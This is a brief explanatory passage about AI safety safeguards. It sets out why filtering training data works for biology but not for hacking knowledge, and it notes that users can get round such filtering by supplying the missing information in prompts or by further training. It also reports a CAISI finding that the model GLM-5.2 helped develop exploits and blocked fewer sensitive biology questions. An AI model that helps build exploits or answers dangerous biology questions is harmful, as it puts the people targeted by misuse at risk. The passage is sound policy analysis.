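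Filtering training data suits biology because much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge that most users never need. A determined user could still put the missing information into the prompt, or teach it to the model with enough extra training. Filtering out hacking knowledge would remove too much that is useful, because the skills a model needs to find and repair software flaws also help it exploit them.

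The developer also has to be willing to include the safeguard. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. A host can add its own filter to such a model, but the filter protects only that host's service.
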